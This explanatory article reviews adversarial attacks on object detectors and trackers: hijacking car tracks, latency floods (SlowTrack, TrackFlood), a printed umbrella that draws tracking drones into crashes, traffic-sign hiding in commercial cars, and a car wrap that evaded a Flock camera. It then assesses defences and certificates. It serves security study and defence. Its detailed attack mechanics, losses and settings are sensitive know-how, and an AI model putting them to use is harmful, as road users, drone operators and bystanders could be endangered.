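A wrong box does no harm until other software acts on it. In a car, that software usually includes a tracker and a planner, which decides when to brake or steer. A drone may steer by the size of a single box, and a roadside camera may use boxes to decide which vehicles to log. Some of these products correct a detector's errors, while others make the errors last longer or move in response to them.

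### What a tracker does with each frame

Most self-driving software uses tracking by detection. The detector finds boxes in every frame, and the tracker links them into lasting objects called tracks. It repeats four steps:

1. Predict. A Kalman filter, which estimates position and speed from past boxes, calculates where each tracked object should be now.
2. Match. The tracker compares the predicted boxes with the new ones, usually by IoU, and pairs them so that the total mismatch is as small as possible.
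3. Update. Each matched track moves towards its new box and adjusts its speed. A box that matches nothing starts a provisional track.
4. Retire. The tracker deletes tracks that have gone too long without a match.

Two settings determine how much detection error the tracker tolerates. The hit count, H, is the number of consecutive frames in which a new object must be detected before the tracker confirms it. The reserved age, R, is the number of frames for which the tracker keeps an unmatched track. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites recommended values of 0.2 seconds for H and 2 seconds for R, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second. With these settings, the false "person" on the postbox has to appear in six consecutive frames before the tracker confirms it, and the detector can miss the stop sign for almost two seconds without the tracker deleting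 its track.

Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack that only erases boxes needs a success rate above 98 percent to change the tracks. They calculated this figure from the settings, which require the attack to work in 60 frames in a row. One failure in 60 is a success rate of 98.3 percent. If frames were independent, an attack with that rate would succeed in every frame of a given 60-frame run only 36 percent of the time. Real successes come in streaks, though, because a sticker that works at one distance will often work in the next few frames too, so the length of the longest streak matters more than the average success rate. The required streak depends heavily on R, and Jia and colleagues say that real systems often use smaller values. At R = 5, which they also tested, five frames are enough.

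A tracker may also keep a track in memory without reporting it. In the trackers that *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes, an unmatched track becomes "lost", and only active tracks go to the output. The planner would then stop receiving the stop sign at the first missed frame, even though the tracker could pick it up again later. An assessor should check whether lost tracks reach the planner before relying on the tracker to hide brief errors.

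### Hijacking a track

An attacker can also target the tracker. In the tracker hijacking attack by Jia and colleagues, a patch on the back of a car erases the car's real box for a few frames and creates a false one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the false box to the existing track and records sideways motion. When the real box returns, the track has drifted too far away to match it.

Suppose the tracker accepts any match with an IoU of at least 0.3 (an invented setting). The nearer car's box is 220 pixels wide. A false box 110 pixels to the side passes because its IoU with the old one is 110/330, or 0.33. If the Kalman filter gives the new box full weight, it records a speed of 110 pixels per frame, and its prediction for the next frame is 220 pixels from the car's true position. The real box doesn't overlap that prediction at all, so one false frame is enough to prevent a match.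 If the filter adopts only half the shift and half the speed, its prediction is off by 110 pixels. The real box still matches, and the attacker needs at least one more frame.

Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 20 driving clips, using YOLOv3 and a common tracker design. It needed two to three consecutive frames on average. Attacking a single frame succeeded in 30 or 50 percent of cases, depending on the filter's settings, and attacking three frames succeeded nearly every time. An attack that only erased boxes succeeded at most 25 percent of the time unless it lasted for R frames.

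The false track can last for two seconds after the attack ends, while the real car stays missing until it has been detected for six frames, or 0.2 seconds. A parked car's track can drift into the lane and make an approaching car brake hard, while the track of a car in front can drift out of the lane. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car covers 56 metres in two seconds but less than 6 in 0.2 seconds, so needless braking looks more serious than briefly missing the car in front, unless the cars are already very close.

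Jia and colleagues ran these tests digitally, on clips they picked by hand. They counted an attack as successful when the real box no longer matched any track. The tests didn't include a vehicle or simulator reacting to the result, so they show a weakness in the tracker that may or may not affect a planner's braking commands.

### Filling the tracker with false objects

An attacker can make matching slower. The tracker compares every track with every new box, so six tracks and six boxes need 36 comparisons. Attacks that flood NMS have limited effect on matching time because detectors usually cap the number of boxes they return.

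SlowTrack gets around this limit by building up tracks over many frames. It creates false boxes in one part of the picture until the tracker confirms them, then moves to another part. Each batch reappears briefly before the tracker would delete it. With 300 boxes per frame and lost tracks kept for 30 frames, the tracker could hold up to 9,000 tracks and make 2.7 million comparisons per frame.

Ma and colleagues tested four combinations of detector and tracker on two datasets and three Nvidia graphics cards. On average, tracking time increased by 453.8 times its normal value and total pipeline time by 28.4 times, so the pipeline took 29.4 times as long as normal. Three of the 24 results, all from a tracker called FairMOT on one dataset, raise the tracking average with increases of 1,573 to 2,648 times. The median tracking increase is about 236 times.

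SlowTrack raised the processing time of YOLOv5 with SORT, a simple tracker, from about 21 to 1,082 milliseconds per frame on an RTX 2080 Ti. Overload, which attacks only the detector, raised it to 411 milliseconds. Raising the detector's confidence threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 reduced SlowTrack's effect on the number of tracks by only about a quarter.

Ma and colleagues also estimated how often such delays would cause a crash. They ran Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, in a driving simulator in two scenes, one where another car changes lanes and one at a junction with a stop sign. SlowTrack's delays caused a crash in 76 of 80 runs (95 percent), and there were no crashes without an attack. But the researchers measured the delays separately and inserted them into Apollo, so the runs show what happens when perception is this late but don't show whether an attacker could cause such a delay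 on a real road. An attacker needs the detector's weights to use SlowTrack, and Ma and colleagues say its physical effectiveness is unclear.

*SlowPerception* (2024) studies that question with a projector. In its physical test, a camera filmed projected patterns from the position of a car that was driving, slowing down or turning. Perception software then took an average of 2.5 seconds per frame, with about 1,900 tracks in memory. This delay was shorter than in its digital tests but far too long for driving. The attack requires a projector aimed at the scene and enough darkness for the pattern to be visible.

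### Slowing the tracker behind an NMS-free detector

TrackFlood, published in September 2026, changes the running time of detectors without NMS by no more than 1 percent. But its false boxes still reach the tracker, and Gu and colleagues measured how much these boxes slow the whole pipeline. They tested small versions of YOLOv10 and YOLO26 and a larger RT-DETR on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin board, with the detector running on the GPU and the tracker on the CPU.

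For the two YOLO models, the attack raises this sum over all candidates:

L = Σᵢ σ(50(cᵢ − 0.25)) + 0.1 · spread

Here cᵢ is a candidate's confidence, σ is the sigmoid, and 0.25 is the confidence threshold. A candidate at 0.20 adds 0.08 to the sum, one at 0.30 adds 0.92, and one at 0.90 adds 1. The attacker gains almost nothing by pushing a false box far above the threshold, so the optimisation produces many weak boxes instead of a few strong ones. The second term rewards boxes that are far apart, because the tracker is then more likely to start a separate track for each. RT-DETR resisted this version, so Gu and colleagues pushed every query's confidence towards 0.55 for that model.

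The attack used one perturbation per detector, computed in advance and added unchanged to every test frame from KITTI, a set of driving videos. The table gives the combined running time of the detector and tracker, as a multiple of the normal time, and the share of frames that missed a 33-millisecond deadline.

| Detector | Tracker | Time at 8/255 | Missed | Time at 32/255 | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
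| YOLOv10 | ByteTrack | 1.47× | 0% | 6.90× | 62% |
| YOLO26 | ByteTrack | 1.18× | 0% | 3.10× | 0% |
| RT-DETR | ByteTrack | 1.09× | 0% | 1.90× | 26% |
| YOLOv10 | OC-SORT | 2.11× | 0% | 13.54× | 100% |
| YOLO26 | OC-SORT | 1.37× | 0% | 5.09× | 72% |
| RT-DETR | OC-SORT | 1.11× | 0% | 2.19× | 78% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, the attack clearly works but does little damage. With ByteTrack, even the slowest 1 percent of RT-DETR frames took only about 21 milliseconds. These times exclude preprocessing, which could add up to 10 milliseconds and still just meet the deadline. The severe results need changes of up to 32 brightness levels, which is four times the usual limit and much easier to see.

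In a fifth tracker setup, BoT-SORT with correction for camera movement, the percentage of missed deadlines overstates the attack's effect. The correction takes so long that, with RT-DETR, the setup was too slow almost regardless of the attack. It missed the deadline in 70 percent of frames at 4/255, where the attack added 1 percent to the running time, and in 85 percent at 8/255, where the attack added 6 percent.

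Ma and colleagues' tests of their SlowTrack attack also included ByteTrack, and the attack made the whole pipeline take 10 to 16 times as long. SlowTrack fits its perturbation to each video and increased the number of tracks more than a hundredfold. In one of Gu and colleagues' tests, a fixed perturbation for YOLOv10 raised the average number of tracks from 2.3 to 9.1. The two papers also measure perturbation size differently, so their results don't show how much of the gap between these increases comes from removing NMS.

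The results also vary between perturbations made in the same way. For RT-DETR with ByteTrack at 8/255, Gu and colleagues report slowdowns from 1.05 to 1.22 times in different measurements. In the measurement with the largest slowdown, RT-DETR's boxes rose from 22.8 to 65.4 per frame and the tracker took 2.22 times as long, but the detector's time stayed fixed, so the total time grew by a smaller factor. A product that runs the two stages in parallel would slow down only once the tracker became slower than the detector.

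Gu, Gao and colleagues make a related point in their survey of latency attacks. Whether a slower model causes a failure depends on how much spare time the pipeline has, whether delays pile up, and what the product does with a late result. For example, a car that slows down when its perception is late faces a different problem than a car that keeps driving on old boxes.

Many of the false boxes were labeled as chairs, umbrellas or a dining table. A car could easily discard these boxes before tracking. Gu and colleagues did not test an attack restricted to cars, people and other classes that matter for driving.

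### Capping the boxes that enter the tracker

Gu and colleagues proposed a filter between the detector and tracker that admits at most K boxes per frame. The detector already has a limit of 300 boxes, but that is far too high to help. They also tried a cap of three boxes for each region of the picture, since the attack scatters its false boxes. The table gives results for ByteTrack at 8/255, along with the share of boxes from clean frames that each cap let through.

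| Detector | Cap | Clean boxes kept | Time under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | None | 100% | 1.08× |
| RT-DETR | 20 | 70% | 1.06× |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 42% | 1.01× |
| RT-DETR | 3 per region | 33% | 1.04× |
| YOLO26 | None | 100% | 1.17× |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 95% | 1.10× |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 67% | 1.03× |
| YOLO26 | 3 per region | 88% | 1.09× |

A cap of 10 is a bad choice for RT-DETR. It discards 58 percent of the boxes on every ordinary frame and saves about 7 percent of the running time, when every frame was already meeting its deadline. Some of the discarded boxes may have been duplicates or errors, since Gu and colleagues didn't check the boxes against real objects. The cap might be worthwhile against the 32/255 attack, but they report no results for that case.

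In the example frame, a cap of 5 would remove the bicycle, which has the lowest confidence at 0.31, and keep the false "person" on the postbox at 0.42. As with a cap on the candidates entering NMS, an attacker could use high-scoring false boxes to push out real objects. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and tested only an attack that ignores the cap. The cap also doesn't necessarily keep the number of tracks low. With 10 boxes per frame and tracks kept for 30 frames, the tracker could still accumulate about 300 tracks.

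A sensible cap would be well above what the busiest scenes in normal use require, and would exempt people and other vulnerable road users. It would limit an extreme flood but not a mild one, which the pipeline can usually handle anyway.

### Drones that steer by the size of a box

A drone that follows a person can keep its distance by keeping the box around the person the same size. If the box shrinks, the drone flies closer. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the NDSS 2026 security conference, exploits this with a printed umbrella. When the person opens it towards the drone, the pattern makes the tracker draw a box around only part of the umbrella.

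Suppose the drone follows a person 1.7 metres tall from 12 metres away, and the pattern shrinks the box until it covers only 0.5 metres of the umbrella. The drone then has to approach to 12 × 0.5 / 1.7, or 3.5 metres, to make that half metre look as large as the whole person did. Xie and colleagues derive the same rule in general form, but they define the shrink rate as a ratio of areas and then use it as a ratio of lengths. A box with half the area has sides 0.71 times as long, so it would bring the drone to 71 percent of its starting distance, rather than the half given in the paper.

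With a fixed pattern, the drone stops approaching once the smaller box has grown back to the original size. Xie and colleagues therefore optimised some umbrellas over a simulated approach, so that the box covers less and less of the pattern as the drone comes closer. They tested these with full knowledge of the tracking model, while a person carried the drone forward by hand. Both umbrellas of this kind brought the drone to within half a metre in every trial, and none of the four ordinary ones did. The two optimised umbrellas also had a 100 percent success rate at bringing the drone within 9 metres, but this is weaker evidence because the trials started from 6 to 12 metres and some met that condition from the beginning.

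They then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without access to the drones' software.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crash (within 0.5 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 80% |

Xie and colleagues demonstrated on the Mini 4 Pro that a person can catch a drone with a net gun at 9 metres. They suspect that the two smaller drones crash because they lack checks the Mini has. The starting distance could also explain much of the difference, because those two had only 1.5 metres to cover, while the Mini had 11.5.

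The only umbrella that fooled the commercial drones was an ordinary one, without the simulated approach, whose pattern happened to look like a standing person. The other umbrellas failed, which suggests that covering the body with an umbrella is not enough by itself. A recording of the DJI controller's screen also shows the box shrinking onto part of the pattern just before the drone descends.

The open models in these tests are single-object trackers, which search each frame for whatever the user selected at the start, rather than object detectors. But a drone that steered by the size of a detector's boxes would have the same weakness. Label-based tests would miss it, because the system is still following the right target with high confidence when it flies into the umbrella. An independent distance measurement would expose the error.

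### Traffic signs in commercial cars

Laboratory attacks did much worse against cars on sale. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. The four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but the paper does not report which car gave which result. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs.

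They reproduced three published attacks that hide signs and prepared each on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They tested 30 combinations of attack, model, car and sign, driving each three times. In 28 combinations, the car displayed the sign correctly every time. The other two hid a stop sign from one car in all three runs. One of these used the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, which had the lowest success rate on unfamiliar models in the original papers, at 18.9 percent. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8 percent, failed against every car. Success on one unfamiliar model is evidently a poor predictor of success on another.

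Wang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the cars keep signs in memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position. An ordinary tracker would have dropped it within about three seconds.

With such a memory, an attack that hides a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If the attack has a 90 percent chance at each of 20 independent moments, its overall chance is only 12 percent. An attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once, because the car then keeps the false sign in memory. A 10 percent chance at each of the 20 moments gives it an 88 percent chance overall. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier hiding attacks to account for this memory, some with reported success rates of about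 50 to 90 percent fell to 6.6 percent or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, however. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the one car the attacks fooled had memory. The attacker's ignorance of the models inside the cars probably mattered at least as much.

The tests may also have favoured the cars. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 miles per hour in an empty rooftop car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign. The approach takes 22 seconds at that speed but less than 4 at 30 miles per hour, so the cars had many more chances to detect the sign. They did not test false signs on the cars, although their analysis suggests that these are the greater danger. Their estimate that the results cover at least a third of US cars with sign recognition is too generous, because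 it counts all sales of five brands when they tested only one model from each of four brands.

An attack counted as successful if the sign was missing from the car's display when the driver needed it. A missing stop sign may have no consequence in a car that only informs the driver, but it could cause a collision in one that brakes for signs.

### A wrapped car and a Flock camera

On 7 August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen had a 2009 Toyota Yaris, wrapped in a computer-generated pattern, driven past a Flock camera at the Def Con conference in Las Vegas. Flock's cameras log each vehicle's number plate, make, colour and other features, and the company says more than 4,500 police agencies use them. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock’s Cameras Couldn’t Tell*, the camera recorded the Yaris but did not classify it as a car. Bitdefender reports that the detection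 software logged nothing, and that Swearingen said the wheels had been a challenge.

This would be a missed-object attack on a deployed product. A person watching the video would still see the car, but a police officer searching the database would not find it.

According to Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, the public evidence consists of one test on one camera, with no independent audit, raw logs or complete video. A single pass can't establish a success rate. The missing logs matter because these cameras also fail without any attack, and from outside, a car that the detector missed looks the same as one that the camera failed to save. The Blaze's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026) relays an analysis by Wired and 404 Media of data from another Flock camera, which had logged about 27,000 storage errors in roughly three weeks, as well as crashes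 and restarts.

The same analysis found that the camera detects vehicles, people and number plates and crops the images, while Flock's servers read the plate and identify the vehicle's model. If the detector draws no box, the servers may have nothing to identify. But the camera detects plates separately from vehicles, so a wrap that hides the bodywork would not necessarily hide the plate.

Swearingen's project, noRecognition, has published more extensive results from digital tests. Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* reports 31.7 million trials against eleven targets, with simulated printing and filming and full access to the models' weights. Even under these conditions, which favour the attacker, the best result against a detector taken from a real camera was 148 misses in 240 attempts, or 61.7 percent. The highest miss rate on YOLOv5 was 90 percent.

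Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) goes further, saying that the patterns defeated eleven surveillance algorithms and can therefore also fool Axon body cameras and devices running Clearview AI. According to the project, no single pattern beats all eleven. The only documented physical test is the one with the Yaris. Driving the same car past the camera repeatedly, with and without the wrap, and checking the camera's logs would show how well the pattern works.

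## Hardening a detector and proving limits on attacks

Safe resizing and caps on the number of boxes repair particular steps of the pipeline, but they don't stop a printed pattern from hiding a person from the network. Developers have borrowed several defences against such patterns from classifier research. Each one had to be changed because a detector returns many boxes, and some work less well than they do on classifiers.

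### Removing patches before detection

One approach cleans the image before detection and leaves the network unchanged. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences against patches in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. Most of these defences look for the patch and mask or repair that part of the image. Averaged over 11 detectors, average precision for people was 30.7 with no defence and about 76 with each of the three best defences, PAD, NAPGuard and NutNet. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video, while NutNet was among the fastest.

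The patches behind these averages targeted only the detector. Zheng and colleagues also found that attackers can get past many of the defences by adapting to them. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten similar defences on Faster R-CNN against such an attacker. NAPGuard, which had averaged 85.8 on Faster R-CNN in the earlier benchmark, scored 47.0 against an adapted patch, compared with 37.3 for no defence. The two tests used different patches, so adaptation may not explain the whole drop from 85.8. Against patterns that covered a person's clothing, none of the ten defences scored above 6.0.

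### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the network's weights instead. In each round, the developer attacks the current model and then trains it on the attacked images:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f(x + δ; θ), y) over all δ within the budget ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the change δ that raises the loss L most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the changed images. A detector's loss has several parts, and a single change to the image has to raise them all.

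Changing a pixel can raise one loss and lower the other. Suppose brightening a pixel by one level would raise the class loss by 0.03 and lower the box loss by 0.02. The sum rises by 0.01, so the attack brightens the pixel, even though this makes the predicted box slightly more accurate. Training on the resulting image does little to help the network resist attacks on the box.

In 2019, Zhang and Wang published an early method for hardening detectors, which generates attacks from the class loss and from the box loss so that neither dominates. Lébé and colleagues used it to retrain SSD on PASCAL VOC and tested the result with a total change of up to 5. Spread evenly over SSD's 300 by 300 input, that is about 2.5 brightness levels per colour value. Retraining raised mAP from 0.8 to 16.8 under an attack on the class loss, and from 1.7 to 33.3 under an attack on the box loss. On clean images,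 mAP fell from 78.7 to 64.1. A version with batch normalization, a common layer that rescales a network's features, scored 46.6 on clean images and was also less robust.

### PBCAT: patches and faint noise together

Training against small changes to every pixel doesn't necessarily protect against a patch, so PBCAT trains against both at once. Li and colleagues build each training image by adding

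δ = δ_patch ⊙ M + δ_global

where δ_global changes every pixel by at most 4 brightness levels, δ_patch changes pixels by up to 64, and the mask M confines the patch to selected squares.

PBCAT places patches at random positions inside the boxes of about half the objects. If the patch always sat in the same spot, the network could learn to find boxes by looking for patches. The side of each patch is 0.28 times the diagonal of the box, so the nearer car's 220 by 140 pixel box would get a 74-pixel square. The method cuts this square into 64 smaller ones and keeps the 32 where the loss is most sensitive to the pixels. Patch training for classifiers usually tries several positions for one patch per image, which would be very slow with a dozen objects. PBCAT gets the gradients for all objects from one pass through the network and uses the same pass to update the weights.

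Li and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN against an attacker with full access to the model. The attacks were AdvPatch, a patch on a person, and AdvTexture and AdvCaT, clothing patterns rendered on a simulated person. The scores are average precision for detecting people.

| Training | Clean photographs | AdvPatch | Clean simulation | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
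| Small changes only (AdvOD) | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT training includes no clothing patterns, so these results suggest that the detector learned more than how to ignore one kind of patch. The exact AdvTexture figure is uncertain because other tables in the paper give 63.3 for what appears to be the same model.

The faint noise is essential. A detector trained with square patches alone scored 35.4 against AdvPatch, slightly worse than one trained the ordinary way, and below 2 against both clothing patterns. Adding the noise raised the AdvPatch score to 72.8. Choosing the most sensitive squares then added 5 points against AdvPatch and more than 35 against each clothing pattern.

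The gains varied more on other detectors. On FCOS, training against small changes alone lowered the AdvPatch score from 53.9 with no defence to 29.9, so a defence against one attack made another more effective. PBCAT reached 58.0, 28 points above that training but only 4 above no defence. On DN-DETR, a relative of DETR, PBCAT scored 56.8 against AdvCaT but 16.8 against AdvTexture.

Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough because printing usually weakens an attack. They also ran the detector on four videos of people in adversarial clothes and report that it found the wearers in most frames, but they don't give a count.

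### Starting from a robust backbone

PBCAT starts from a robust backbone, a ResNet-50 that other researchers had already trained on attacked ImageNet photographs. Li and colleagues consider such a backbone necessary for adversarial training of detectors to succeed, and their results offer some support. A detector they trained with Zhang and Wang's method from an ordinary backbone scored 1.4 against AdvTexture, while AdvOD, which starts from a robust one, scored 30.5. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the backbone may not account for the whole difference.

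This is a problem for anyone using YOLO, because its backbones are custom designs and Li and colleagues found no robust versions to download. They therefore left YOLO out of their tests. The developer of a YOLO26 product would first have to train a robust backbone on a large collection of photographs. Training Faster R-CNN on eight Nvidia 3090 cards took 44 hours with PBCAT and 34 with AdvOD, not counting the time needed to train the backbone.

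Some developers have too few images for adversarial training. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) considers a fixed overhead traffic camera with fewer than 1,000 labelled images from the site. It uses the existing hand-drawn bounding boxes to black out the background and to paste random, non-adversarial patches on the cars. The last phase of training mixes in the original images, because otherwise the network might learn that anything not black is a car. Under attack, the detector's confidence was up to 0.32 higher with this defence than with earlier ones. This figure can't be compared with PBCAT's, which is for average precision. Blacking out the background could also remove some of the context that helps a detector recognise a distant sign.

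### Limiting how strongly a network can react

Adversarial training depends on the attacks that the developer chose. A Lipschitz constraint instead limits how much any change to the input can alter the output. A network g has a Lipschitz constant L if

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖

for every image x and every change δ. With L = 1, a total change of 3 in the image can move the output by at most 3.

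The limits of successive layers multiply. Ten layers that each stretch differences by a factor of up to 1.5 could together stretch them by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. In LipSSD, Lébé and colleagues therefore constrain most layers of SSD to a limit of 1, using weight matrices as close as possible to pure rotations. Matrices that shrink differences would also meet the limit, but little of the signal would remain after many layers. A looser version, SLipSSD, rescales the layers to regain some accuracy.

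| Data and total change | Detector | Clean | Attack on class loss | Attack on box loss | TOG, hiding objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| PASCAL VOC, 3 | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 19.5 |
| PASCAL VOC, 3 | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 |
| KITTI, 1 | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| KITTI, 1 | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 63.8 | 76.3 |
| KITTI, 1 | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 75.9 |

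On the KITTI driving images, LipSSD lost only 3 points of clean mAP, but the attacks were much weaker than in the VOC test. The KITTI input is 1024 by 1024 pixels, so a total change of 1 spread evenly is about 0.14 of a brightness level, compared with 1.5 levels for VOC. With a total change of 3 on KITTI, the attack on the box loss reduced LipSSD to 48.9 mAP and SSD to 7.0.

Lipschitz constraints and adversarial training work well together. Lébé and colleagues trained SLipSSD with Zhang and Wang's adversarial training method and compared it with an SSD trained the same way. SLipSSD did slightly worse against the two attacks used in training but better against the other four, by up to 15 points. Its mAP on clean images was 61.2, compared with 64.1 for SSD.

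LipSSD takes about twice as long to train as SSD but runs at the same speed. It also can't start from ordinary pretrained weights, which may partly explain its low clean score on VOC. Lébé and colleagues avoided transformers because there is no settled way to constrain their attention layers, and they found YOLO's modules harder to control than SSD's. For now, the method is therefore easiest to apply to SSD, which few people would choose for a new product.

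### From one label to a list of boxes

A defence that survives every attack in a test may still fail against a stronger attack. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. For a classifier, it only has to show that one label can't change. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a common method of computing a lower and an upper bound on each class score over all images within that limit. If "stop sign" always scores at least 2.1 and no other class can exceed 1.8, the label can't change. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a single run of a Lipschitz-constrained classifier is enough to compute a guarantee.

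Some other tasks are fairly easy to certify because the number of outputs is fixed. For models that label every pixel, *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) computes the largest number of pixels an attack could relabel, and from that the largest share of an object's pixels the model could miss. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) covers classifiers that list everything in a picture without locating it. Its certificates guarantee a minimum precision and recall whatever the attacker prints on the patch.

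A detector's certificate must guarantee, for each object, that some box will remain, that its label won't change, and that its edges can't move beyond certain limits. To rule out phantom objects, it must also limit how many boxes the detector can return. NMS makes this difficult. In the earlier example of three overlapping boxes, a change of 0.06 in one score can turn two reported cars into one. LipSSD has no certificate, partly because it leaves the layers that predict box positions unconstrained.

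### Median smoothing

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, published what they believed was the first certified defence for detectors. It treats the whole detector, including NMS, as a black box and works as follows:

1. Make 2,000 copies of the image, add random noise to each and run a denoiser on it. The noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 brightness levels.
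2. Run the detector on every copy.
3. Work out which boxes belong together across copies. The method groups them by label and by position in a 3 × 3 grid, then sorts each group by location.
4. For every edge of every box, sort the 2,000 values and report the median.

Classifier defences usually take an average or a majority vote, but averages work badly for boxes. If the stop sign's left edge is predicted at 1009, 1010, 1010, 1011 and 1300 across five copies, the mean is 1068 and the median is 1010.

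The certificate comes from looking further out in the same sorted list. If an attacker changes the image by a total of at most ε, the median after the attack must lie between two percentiles of the values before it:

lower = Φ(−ε/σ), upper = Φ(ε/σ)

Here Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. Chiang and colleagues use ε = 0.36, so ε/σ is 1.44 and the percentiles are 7.5 and 92.5. In a list of 2,000 values, these are around the 150th and the 1,850th. Because the 2,000 copies are only a sample, the method uses more extreme values, roughly the 100th and the 1,900th, so that each bound is correct with 99.999 percent confidence.

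Suppose those two values are 1007 and 1013 for the sign's left edge, and the other three edges can also move by 3 pixels either way. In the worst case, the box shrinks on every side, from 52 pixels across to 46. Its IoU with the true box is then 46²/52², or 0.78, so the certificate holds if the required IoU is 0.5. If each edge could move by 8 pixels, the box might shrink to 36 pixels across, with an IoU of 0.48, and the certificate would fail. The nearer car would still have an IoU of 0.82 after the same movement, so large objects are much easier to certify.

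The method also covers vanishing, where the detector misses the sign. When this happens in a noisy copy, the method records infinity for the sign's edges. If it happens in more than about 100 of the 2,000 copies (5 percent), the upper bound becomes infinite and the sign has no certificate.

Few objects in real photographs can be certified. On COCO, smoothing lowered YOLOv3's AP from 48.7 to 31.9. The certified AP, the score a detector is guaranteed to keep, was 4.2 for YOLOv3 and 1.5 for Faster R-CNN. These guarantees are probably pessimistic. When Chiang and colleagues attacked the smoothed detector with DAG, recall fell by only 1.1 percent, although a 20-step attack is a fairly light test.

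The limit on the attacker is also very tight. For an input of 416 by 416 pixels, a total change of 0.36 would let the attacker alter about 1.6 percent of the colour values by one brightness level each, and a patch far exceeds this limit. Because the detector has to run 2,000 times per image, a model that takes 0.03 seconds per run would need a minute for each image.

### ObjectSeeker: hiding the patch from the detector

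*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) certifies detectors against a patch that hides objects. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs an ordinary detector, then does the same for the other side. That makes 120 masked images, plus the original.

Wherever the attacker puts a single patch, some of these masks will usually cover it completely. The attacker can't influence what the detector finds in those masked images. If one of them leaves enough of the stop sign visible, the detector will find it.

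Simply adding up the boxes from 121 images would produce many duplicates. ObjectSeeker drops a box from a masked image if more than 60 percent of it lies inside a box of the same class from the original image, and merges the rest into clusters. An attacker could try to exploit this by creating a misleading box in the original image that causes ObjectSeeker to drop the good one. Xiang and colleagues prove that this can't remove the object entirely. If a masked image yields a box b for an object with true box g, the final list must contain a box that covers more than

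(0.6 × area of b − area of b outside g) / area of g

of the object. Suppose the detector sees only the left half of the stop sign and draws a box of 26 by 52 pixels around it. Nothing lies outside the sign, so the guarantee is 0.6 × 1,352 / 2,704, or 30 percent. Whatever the attacker prints on the patch, some box labelled "stop sign" will cover at least that much of it.

Certified recall is the share of real objects with such a guarantee. The results below are for a square patch that covers 1 percent of the image, at a confidence threshold where the detector finds 80 percent of objects on VOC and 60 percent on COCO.

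| Detector and data | AP without defence | AP with ObjectSeeker | Certified recall, patch far away | Patch close by | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOR, VOC | 94.3 | 92.9 | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| Swin, VOC | 93.9 | 92.6 | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| YOLOR, COCO | 70.3 | 69.3 | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| Swin, COCO | 69.6 | 68.9 | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |

These guarantees are much more useful than those of median smoothing, with only a small loss of clean accuracy. But if the attacker can reach the object, the last column is the relevant one, and most objects there have no guarantee. This is partly because the patch can be larger than the object. In the 1280 by 720 frame from the car, a patch covering 1 percent of the image is 96 pixels across and could hide the whole 52-pixel stop sign. No defence can find a sign that is completely hidden, so a smaller patch is a better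 test for distant signs.

These results also use a generous definition of success, counting a box if it covers any part of the object. That may be enough to make a car brake for a pedestrian but not to measure the distance to them. For patches far from the object, a variant guarantees an IoU of at least 0.5 for about half the objects on VOC and 40 percent on COCO.

ObjectSeeker's guarantee covers only one patch. When Xiang and colleagues extended it to two smaller patches and tested it on 200 images, certified recall for patches on the object fell to 5.1 percent. ObjectSeeker gives no guarantee against phantom objects and might make them easier to create, since a false box from any of the 121 images can reach the final list. They reduce this risk by requiring higher confidence for boxes from masked images.

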